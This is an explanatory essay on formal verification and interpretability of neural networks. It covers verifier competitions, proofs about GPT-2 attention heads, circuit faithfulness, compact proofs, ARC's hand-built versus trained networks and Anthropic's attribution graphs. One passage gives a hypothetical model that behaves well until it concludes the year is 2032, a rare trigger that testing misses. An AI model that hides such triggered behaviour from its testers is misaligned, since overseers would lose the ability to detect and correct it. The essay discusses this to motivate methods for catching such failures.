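(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and at least −1/2, so the range is half as wide. The lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and both of those extremes would have given a bound of 1 instead of 1/2. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such choices automatically to tighten the final bound.

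*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses a related method, which represents every neuron's value as a weighted sum of shared unknowns, called a zonotope. Here each ReLU becomes x/2 + 1/4, plus an error of at most 1/4. Subtracting one ReLU from the other leaves only the two errors, which again gives a range from −1/2 to 1/2.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining imprecision. If x is at least 0, both neurons output x, and x − x is 0. If x is at most 0, both output 0, so the difference is again 0. These two cases give an exact answer, provided that the verifier tracks how each output depends on x. With intervals alone, the first case would still give [−1, 1]. Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The verifier calculates bounds, splits on a neuron that could still be either on or off, and repeats until it has proved every case or found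 a counterexample.

How hard a property is to prove therefore depends heavily on how many neurons the bounds leave undecided, and that number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built Relusplitter, a tool that turns a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

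VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. In July 2026 its organisers ran 13 of them on cloud computers, with at most six hours for each set of problems. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, deciding 3,164 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had AI write the code.

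The table shows some of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues report, with results for α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Specification | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about the turn it advises, over ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 disproved) |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid throughout a bounded set of states | 12 of 12 (6 proved, 6 disproved) |
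| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proved, 662 disproved) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 (all proved) |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | The class stays the same under small pixel changes | 160 of 200 (127 proved, 33 disproved) |
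| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when one or more of 150,528 pixel values change | 18 of 18 (all proved) |

The first two specifications describe what the system should do across a whole range of situations, whereas the specification for the larger networks is only robustness near particular images. The sentence classifier results are also less impressive than they sound, because the proof starts from numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence. The original ACAS Xu experiments took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds.

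Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests. The two in the contest have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, and the researchers who proposed them had already cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one type of layer to make verification easier. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Another verifier, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer problems. However, the researchers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a verifier that approved everything would have got the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets, so α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

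A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They penalised α,β-CROWN once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say one longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that another program could check. Rounding also makes some answers ambiguous. If a counterexample violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers give full points for finding it but don't penalise a verifier that reported the specification as proved.

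Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a method that penalises loose bounds. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for these networks, the verifier left up to 14% of images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

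The developers of today's leading language models don't publish how large those models are, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the vision transformers.

Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they accept so many possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every prompt. With the 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words) that the 2019 model GPT-2 uses, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that reads the weights still needs a compact description of the prompts it covers, such as a pattern they all fit. The paper also rejects trying to simplify verification by building the model so that its output can never change quickly with its input.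 This limit would blur attention, and algorithms often need an attention head to switch sharply from one token to another.

### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

Verifiers can already prove some things about the inside of a language model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. One of their specifications is that the token to which a head attends most stays the same under small changes to the vectors that represent the text:

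∀x: ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ argmaxⱼ sⱼ(x) = argmaxⱼ sⱼ(x₀)

Here sⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and ε is the most that any component can change.

As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the bounds are tighter when the verifier tracks how values are related. Suppose the attention weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, the first two ranges allow a tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and the first and third are at least 0.5 and 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first token always has the largest weight.

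Zhang and colleagues used this method to re-examine a well-known 2023 finding by Kevin Wang and colleagues that heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer are "duplicate token heads", which look back from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 behaved this way in all 60 and head 1 in 36. With ε at 0.0005, the verifier proved that head 10's attention was stable in all 60 sentences, but proved the same for head 1 in only one. With ε at 0.002, it could not prove stability for either head in any sentence.

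These changes are very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the set covered by each proof contains no other sentence. Their results for the whole model are also not strict proofs, because beyond the first layer they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. By that weaker standard, GPT-2's predicted next token stayed ahead of its 20 closest alternatives for 45 of 50 texts, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20. Checking a single attention layer in the next larger version of GPT-2 took about 45 minutes per text.

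Researchers often study a language model through a second network that is easier to read. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each vector in the residual stream from a few features chosen from a long list. A transcoder does the same for the output of a feed-forward layer. Researchers then label the features and explain the model using those labels, which assumes that the second network matches the first.

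Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, put that assumption into a form that a verifier can check. For a sparse autoencoder, the specification is

∀h ∈ H: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

where H is a set of vectors surrounding those that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. The smallest δ that the verifier can prove is an upper limit on the mismatch, and an attack that searches for bad vectors gives a lower limit. For an autoencoder on one of GPT-2's early layers, the verifier proved a typical δ of just under 1. That is about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes in the vectors themselves. Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch is real and not just a product of loose bounds.

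Such mismatches can mislead someone who relies on the labels. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen concern pathogens, but when a synonym replaces one word, they concern workplace culture. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest features remained, on average, after one word in each sentence was replaced.

Training the autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the provable mismatch by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive paraphrasing. This may be due to GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder, since GPT-2's predicted next word changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

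These proofs cover one layer at a time. To join them into a proof about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each layer's outputs, for inputs in its set, fall inside the next layer's set. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the set they can currently handle is about five times too small.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Hadad and colleagues work with circuits, which consist of the network's own components instead of a substitute. To run a circuit C alone, they fix the activations of all the other components at some constant values α, a procedure known as patching. The circuit is input-robust if

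∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_G is the full network, Z contains every input close to certain examples, and δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept.

Verifiers take a single network, but this formula involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network, feed both parts the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. The two parts compute nearly the same thing, so, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a method that ignored their shared input would give bounds too wide to be useful.

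The choice of α is a weak point. Researchers commonly set the other components to zero, or to their average activations, and a circuit may match the network with those values but not with others. A circuit is patching-robust if it gives nearly the right output for an example xⱼ when the other components take the activations h(z) that they would have on any input z in Z:

∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(xⱼ | rest = h(z)) − f_G(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ

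In the paired network for this guarantee, the circuit receives xⱼ, while the full network receives a separate input z and supplies the activations for the circuit's missing components.

To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier proves that the rest still meets the specification. Hadad and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical algorithm that checks only sampled inputs. They used image classifiers of the kind used in VNN-COMP, for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a taxiing aircraft's view of the runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

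| Images | Average size, sampling | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Average size, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. All the circuits from the second algorithm are robust by construction, because it only makes removals it can prove safe, so their robustness is less informative than the comparison with sampling. Most sampled circuits fail on inputs very close to the examples, and circuits with a guarantee need only 2–26% more components. For patching, 33–63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages were robust. Circuits with a guarantee were about the same size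 but took 3 to 90 minutes to find.

Both guarantees concern agreement between circuit and network. If the network misreads a traffic sign, a faithful circuit has to misread it too.

### How small is a minimal circuit?

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ:

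- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Since anything combined with itself cancels, the output of the whole network is just x₂. Four circuits reproduce it, and each meets a stricter standard than the one before:

- **Quasi-minimal:** {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. Removing at least one of the components, such as v₁, breaks the circuit.
- **Locally minimal:** {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing any single component breaks it, although removing v₂ and v₃ together does not.
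- **Subset-minimal:** {v₂, v₄}. Removing any component or group of components breaks it.
- **Cardinally minimal:** {v₁}. No smaller circuit works.

A stricter standard requires more calls to the verifier. In a network with n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes a number of calls proportional to log n, while finding a locally minimal one can take n². The one-pass algorithm described above makes n calls and doesn't always find a subset-minimal circuit, but it always does if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when they require input and patching robustness together, the patching set includes the input set, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching set also counts as possible.

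For the strictest standard, they look for small groups of components such that every working circuit must include at least one component from each group. The size of the smallest set that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs the one-pass algorithm found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller working circuit exists.

The toy network also shows why a faithful circuit does not necessarily explain how the network works. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, whereas {v₂, v₄} calculates x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). Both match the network on every input, so a proof of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either as an explanation.

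### Turning an explanation into a proof

In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about the network's accuracy. They don't try to prove that the explanation is right, but a poor one leads to a long proof or a weak result.

Their 2024 experiments used 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The specification is a lower limit b on accuracy over all possible lists t:

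Pr[N(t) = max(t)] ≥ b, for t drawn uniformly at random

A proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a run of that calculation on a particular network, which produces b. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by counting the run's arithmetic operations.

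The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million, and gets the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. To find a proof that takes less computation, the researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, almost regardless of the order of the list, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore usually dominates the output.

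The next proof uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. Whether the network gets a list right depends on the largest number, the last number (from which the head attends) and the distractors in the other positions. A mixture of distractors can't distort the output more than copies of the worst one, so the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst case for the small effects of order. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and gives the 95.31% guarantee mentioned earlier.

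Shorter proofs also rely on the pattern in the attention scores. Gross and colleagues found that one component, which grows steadily with the size of the number, was about 600 times stronger than the next. A proof can calculate with that component and treat the rest as an error of limited size.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
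| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder error limits | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

These are averages over the 151 networks for a few of the 102 proof strategies the researchers tried. The third and fourth rows show that more careful reasoning can double the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. In general, shorter proofs needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees.

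The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. After they have explained the main pattern, each part of the network still contains small values that look like noise. Nobody knows how the noise in one part combines with the noise in another, so the proof has to assume the most damaging combination. Suppose there are 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If they are independent, they typically add up to about 0.1 in one direction or the other, but the worst case is 1. In one of the strategies, a crude limit on such errors reduced the guarantee from 63.3% to 0.0003%, although the networks were almost always right. A larger model has more parts through which the errors can accumulate. (The mechanistic estimates in the next section avoid the worst-case assumption by giving up the guarantee.)

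Later researchers applied the method to harder tasks, such as modular addition (which works like adding hours on a clock) and group operations, a generalisation that includes combining rotations or rearrangements. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these projects produced meaningful guarantees, and that more detailed explanations again led to better ones.

Group operations are a good test because researchers had already disagreed about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two explanations of the same model, published by different teams in 2023 and 2024, that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They consider compact proofs a promising way to judge between explanations, because a proof lets researchers measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. If one explanation gives a better guarantee for the same number of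 operations, that is a reason to prefer it, although a false explanation could in principle still give a true lower limit on accuracy.

So far, people have had to write the general argument for each kind of network by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies as the main barrier to proofs about larger models. The paper explores whether the proof could instead be derived from the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. The researchers had not yet produced a full proof this way because they still needed to understand better what the attention heads copy.

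The potential saving in computation grows with the length of the list. For lists of ten numbers instead of four, brute force would have to check 64¹⁰ lists, or about 10¹⁸. The number of operations in the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length, so the proof would take about six times as many operations as it does for lists of four.

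## How does a trained network compare with a hand-built one on the same task?

Most of the trained and hand-composed networks described so far do different jobs, so they are hard to compare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has made pairs that do the same job. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC studied three of them closely, then built a more accurate network by hand for each of the three tasks.

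All three read a list of numbers, one at a time, and have to output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step and carry a vector h, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For a list x₀, …, xₙ₋₁,

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + u xₜ)

scores = V hₙ

The network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d hidden neurons, W has d² entries, u has d and V has nd, for a total of d(d + n + 1) parameters. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

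| Length of list | Trained network | Its accuracy | Hand-built network | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 neurons, 10 parameters | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 2 neurons, 10 parameters | 100% |
| 3 | 4 neurons, 32 parameters | 98.5% | Size not stated | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 neurons, 432 parameters | 95.3% | 22 neurons | 99% |

### Two numbers

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it with these weights:

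- u = (+1, −1)
- W has the rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1)
- V has the rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

After the first number, the hidden state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). One of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is x₀ whatever its sign. At the next step, the first neuron's total is therefore

−ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀) + x₁ = x₁ − x₀

and the second neuron's total is the same with the signs reversed. The hidden state becomes (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)). The output weights subtract each of these from the other, so

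scores = (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁)

If x₀ is smaller, position 0 gets a positive score and position 1 a negative one. If x₁ is smaller, the signs are reversed. This proves the network correct for every pair of different real numbers. Rounding doesn't change this, because standard floating-point subtraction never gives the difference between two different numbers the wrong sign.

The trained network's weights have the same signs as the hand-built network's but different sizes. Because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, dividing a neuron's incoming weights by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. ARC first uses this to rescale the trained network so that u is again (+1, −1) and the rows of W are (−p, +q) and (+r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. In the hand-built network, all four are exactly 1.

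Now the ReLUs no longer cancel, and the proof splits into cases. If x₀ is positive, the final hidden state is

(ReLU(x₁ − p x₀), ReLU(r x₀ − x₁))

and if x₀ is negative, q and s take the places of p and r. For either sign of x₀, there is a region where only the first neuron is on, a region where only the second is on, and a region where both are, which makes six in total.

Where only one neuron is on, the answer is right. For example, if x₀ is positive and only the first neuron is on, x₁ is at least r x₀ and so at least x₀, and the output weights correctly favour position 0. All the errors come from the two regions where both neurons are on, which lie on either side of the line x₀ = x₁. There the lead of position 1 over position 0 is

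a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

and the network is right about every pair only if a₀ = a₁. For positive x₀, a₀ = αp + βr and a₁ = α + β, where α and β are positive sums of output weights. The hand-built network makes these equal by setting p and r to 1. Training instead found a p that is too small and an r that is too large, and balanced them against each other to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

The network can therefore be wrong only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the angle between the network's dividing line and the true one, divided by a full turn. This is 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000, and ARC measured almost exactly this rate.

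So people can prove a precise statement about this trained network too. But the statement has an exception, the proof needs six cases instead of one line of algebra, and someone has to read the weights to find out how large the exception is.

### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC calls the figure of 1 in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate. The term, which has no formal definition, means an estimate deduced from a network's structure without assuming that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests that its average output is 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. A statistician would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 outputs are known but nothing yet found in the structure connects them to the rest. To raise the estimate,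 someone would have to find the reason for the pattern.

A mechanistic estimate, unlike the compact proofs in the previous section, can treat unexplained errors as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

The main reason to want such estimates is that sampling can't find rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers who run the model a billion times will probably see nothing if the trigger occurs less than once in a billion runs. Knowing the structure of a failure can reduce the number of samples needed. In one of ARC's examples, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately,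 with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

One of the two ways ARC grades mechanistic estimates is to compare their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 random lists give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and since each list takes about 2,900 multiplications, a laptop can run them all in a moment. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well, given an explanation not much longer than the network itself. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights many times and averages the squared error across the altered networks.

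The two-number network passes easily. Calculating its error rate took a handful of operations, whereas finding more than a few errors by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The other method is surprise accounting, which measures how much of the network's success is still a coincidence after the explanation. One bit of surprise corresponds to a yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone the other way. The total is the surprise of everything the explanation had to check, plus whatever remains surprising about the accuracy afterwards. For the two-number network, ARC counts:

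- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of the four entries of W
- 4 bits for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four regions where one neuron is on
- 22 bits for finding that they agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both of the other regions

The total is 40, with almost nothing left over. (The four comparisons follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, so a tighter explanation would need only 36.) ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but 40 is plausible here because training probably had to balance those coefficients.

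By this standard, a correct proof can be a bad explanation. The verifiers in the previous section can get exact answers by checking every on/off combination of the neurons. Sixteen neurons over ten steps have up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, while the network's 432 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 14,000 bits. An explanation that checked each combination separately would contain far more surprises than training could have put into the network.

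### Three numbers and ten

The three-number network is already too deep for ARC to accept a list of cases as an explanation. ARC's researchers looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let them treat several cases as one. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, one using more computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The network has 32 parameters and is the largest that ARC says it "more-or-less" understands.

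For the ten-number network, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that depend on few others. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

At each step, neuron 2 stores the previous value of h₂ + h₄, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the new number x exceeds it, if any. If the previous sum was the largest number so far, the new sum is the largest including x. By induction, the two neurons keep a running maximum, starting from 0, for as long as the list continues.

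Three more neurons use this pair. The table shows the values all five neurons would hold, with the rounded weights, as the network reads the list 3, 5, 1.

| Neuron | After 3 | After 5 | After 1 | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | The maximum before the newest number |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | How much the newest number raised the maximum |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | The maximum, minus the newest number |
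| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | The maximum without the second-newest number, minus the newest |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | The maximum without the third-newest number, minus the newest |

After the network reads the whole list, neuron 6 holds 2. Adding back the newest number, 1, gives 3, which is the largest number when the 5 is left out. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. A network with such a feature for every position could work out the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

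ARC built that network by hand. It has 22 hidden neurons, forms all ten leave-one-out features, and is right 99% of the time. The features may also explain much of the remaining 1%. Because the hidden state starts at 0, every maximum includes 0, so the features can't identify a second-largest number that is negative. This happens when a list has at most one positive number, which is true of about 11 in 1,024 random lists of ten. An engineer can look for a weakness like this directly when each neuron has a known function.

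The trained network was harder to explain. Most of its other 11 neurons have strong connections to many neurons, so the researchers couldn't continue analyzing them one small group at a time. They didn't find counterparts in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's neurons. They also rounded the weights they did understand, and the resulting errors grow as later neurons build on earlier ones. Above all, they couldn't turn what they had learned into a competitive estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and says matching sampling here would be a major breakthrough.

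Readers who attempted the challenge in replies to the post got somewhat further. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network gets every list right if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. The same reader also described how the network represents positions as points along a spiral. Neither reader estimated the network's accuracy, which would require deducing these patterns from the weights instead of observing them on examples.

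### Progress on random networks

ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method, cumulant propagation, for estimating the average output of an ordinary layered network with random weights. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and higher-order correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases using less than a hundredth as much. It also gave usable estimates for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect.

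The method depends on the weights being random. In a wide random network, activations nearly follow a normal distribution, so a few simple statistics describe them well. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the algorithm would need hints about which ones to track. ARC hopes to collect these hints during training and update them whenever the weights change.

ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random. ARC acknowledged this in June 2026, when it announced a public contest to improve on its algorithms. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase, on networks of 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks in the second phase wider and half as deep, partly to give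 methods like ARC's a better chance.

The recurrent networks in AlgZoo may be harder still. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, because reusing the same weights at every step lets complicated structure develop. Hilton (2026) presented the AlgZoo networks again in an August 31 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and still described matching sampling as an intermediate target that can be surprisingly hard to reach.

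### What the comparison leaves out

In all three pairs the hand-built network is more accurate and easier to understand, but the task suits hand-building because people already know a correct procedure, as they do for addition. ARC only had to express one in ReLU neurons.

The ten-number comparison is also uneven. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and 726 parameters, about two-thirds more parameters than the trained network, which has the same design but only 16 neurons and 432 parameters. The hand-built network had enough neurons for a separate feature for each position. Having fewer neurons may account for some of the tangle in the trained network. The results don't show whether a hand-built 16-neuron network could reach 99%, or whether a trained 22-neuron network would.

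The two-number pair is a cleaner test because both networks have ten parameters. The design can represent an exact solution, but training stopped just short of it. Training minimised a measure of error that depends on how confident the network is, plus a small penalty on large weights. Once the network was wrong only about nearly equal numbers, further training could reduce that total very little.

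ARC designed its hand-built networks after analysing trained ones, and it found the leave-one-out features in the trained network before using them in its own. The researchers couldn't fully explain the trained network, but they understood enough of it to build a better one.

Building a network by hand does not make it correct either. Only the two-number network meets the specification "output the position of the second-largest number" on every list without ties. The other two fail on some lists, and their 99.99% and 99% are accuracy figures, like those of the trained networks.

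### Tracing a language model's steps

No one has a hand-built counterpart for a large language model, so researchers who want to compare it with something understandable have to train the counterpart as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how a team at Anthropic does this. They keep the model's attention layers and replace its feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

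ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k, D_{k→ℓ} holds the weights from those features to layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the original layer ℓ. Training minimises the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the original output while penalising active features. Researchers then label features by looking at texts that activate them.

The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement for an 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original. To leave out easy cases, they used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Their largest version, with 10 million features, matched the original 50% of the time.

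To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding an error node at each layer and token to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns at the values the original model had on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original, and each feature's direct influence on another becomes linear. A feature with activation a that connects to a later feature with weight w contributes aw, and the total reaching the later feature is the sum of all such contributions.

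An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then group related features by hand.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

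The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested the graph against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

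These experiments are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step on this prompt, but they don't establish that it does so for other cities. Lindsey and colleagues say their findings prove only that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published findings cover a small fraction of what the model does.

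We learn little from the exact match on a single prompt, because the error nodes guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The copy and the network agree on that prompt but may differ on similar ones, and they may reach the same output by different mechanisms. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit matches its network on every input in a declared set, which is a much stronger condition, but so far this has been shown only for small image classifiers.

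Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph also can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, though it can show what information moved. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given its first letter, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

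The method has since spread beyond Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, describes a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode replicated and extended the work. But in 2026 Ladner and Althoff still measured a large mismatch between features and model for sparse autoencoders on GPT-2.

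### Full understanding or useful findings?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to pursue the ambitious aim of explaining a network completely or the pragmatic aim of finding partial results that people can use now. One such result would be evidence that a model's stated reasoning differs from what it actually did.

The pragmatic case for studying trained networks is that the models people need to understand already exist, and partial methods work on them. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. Using attribution graphs, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with that word. They learned this without understanding the rest of the model, and found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

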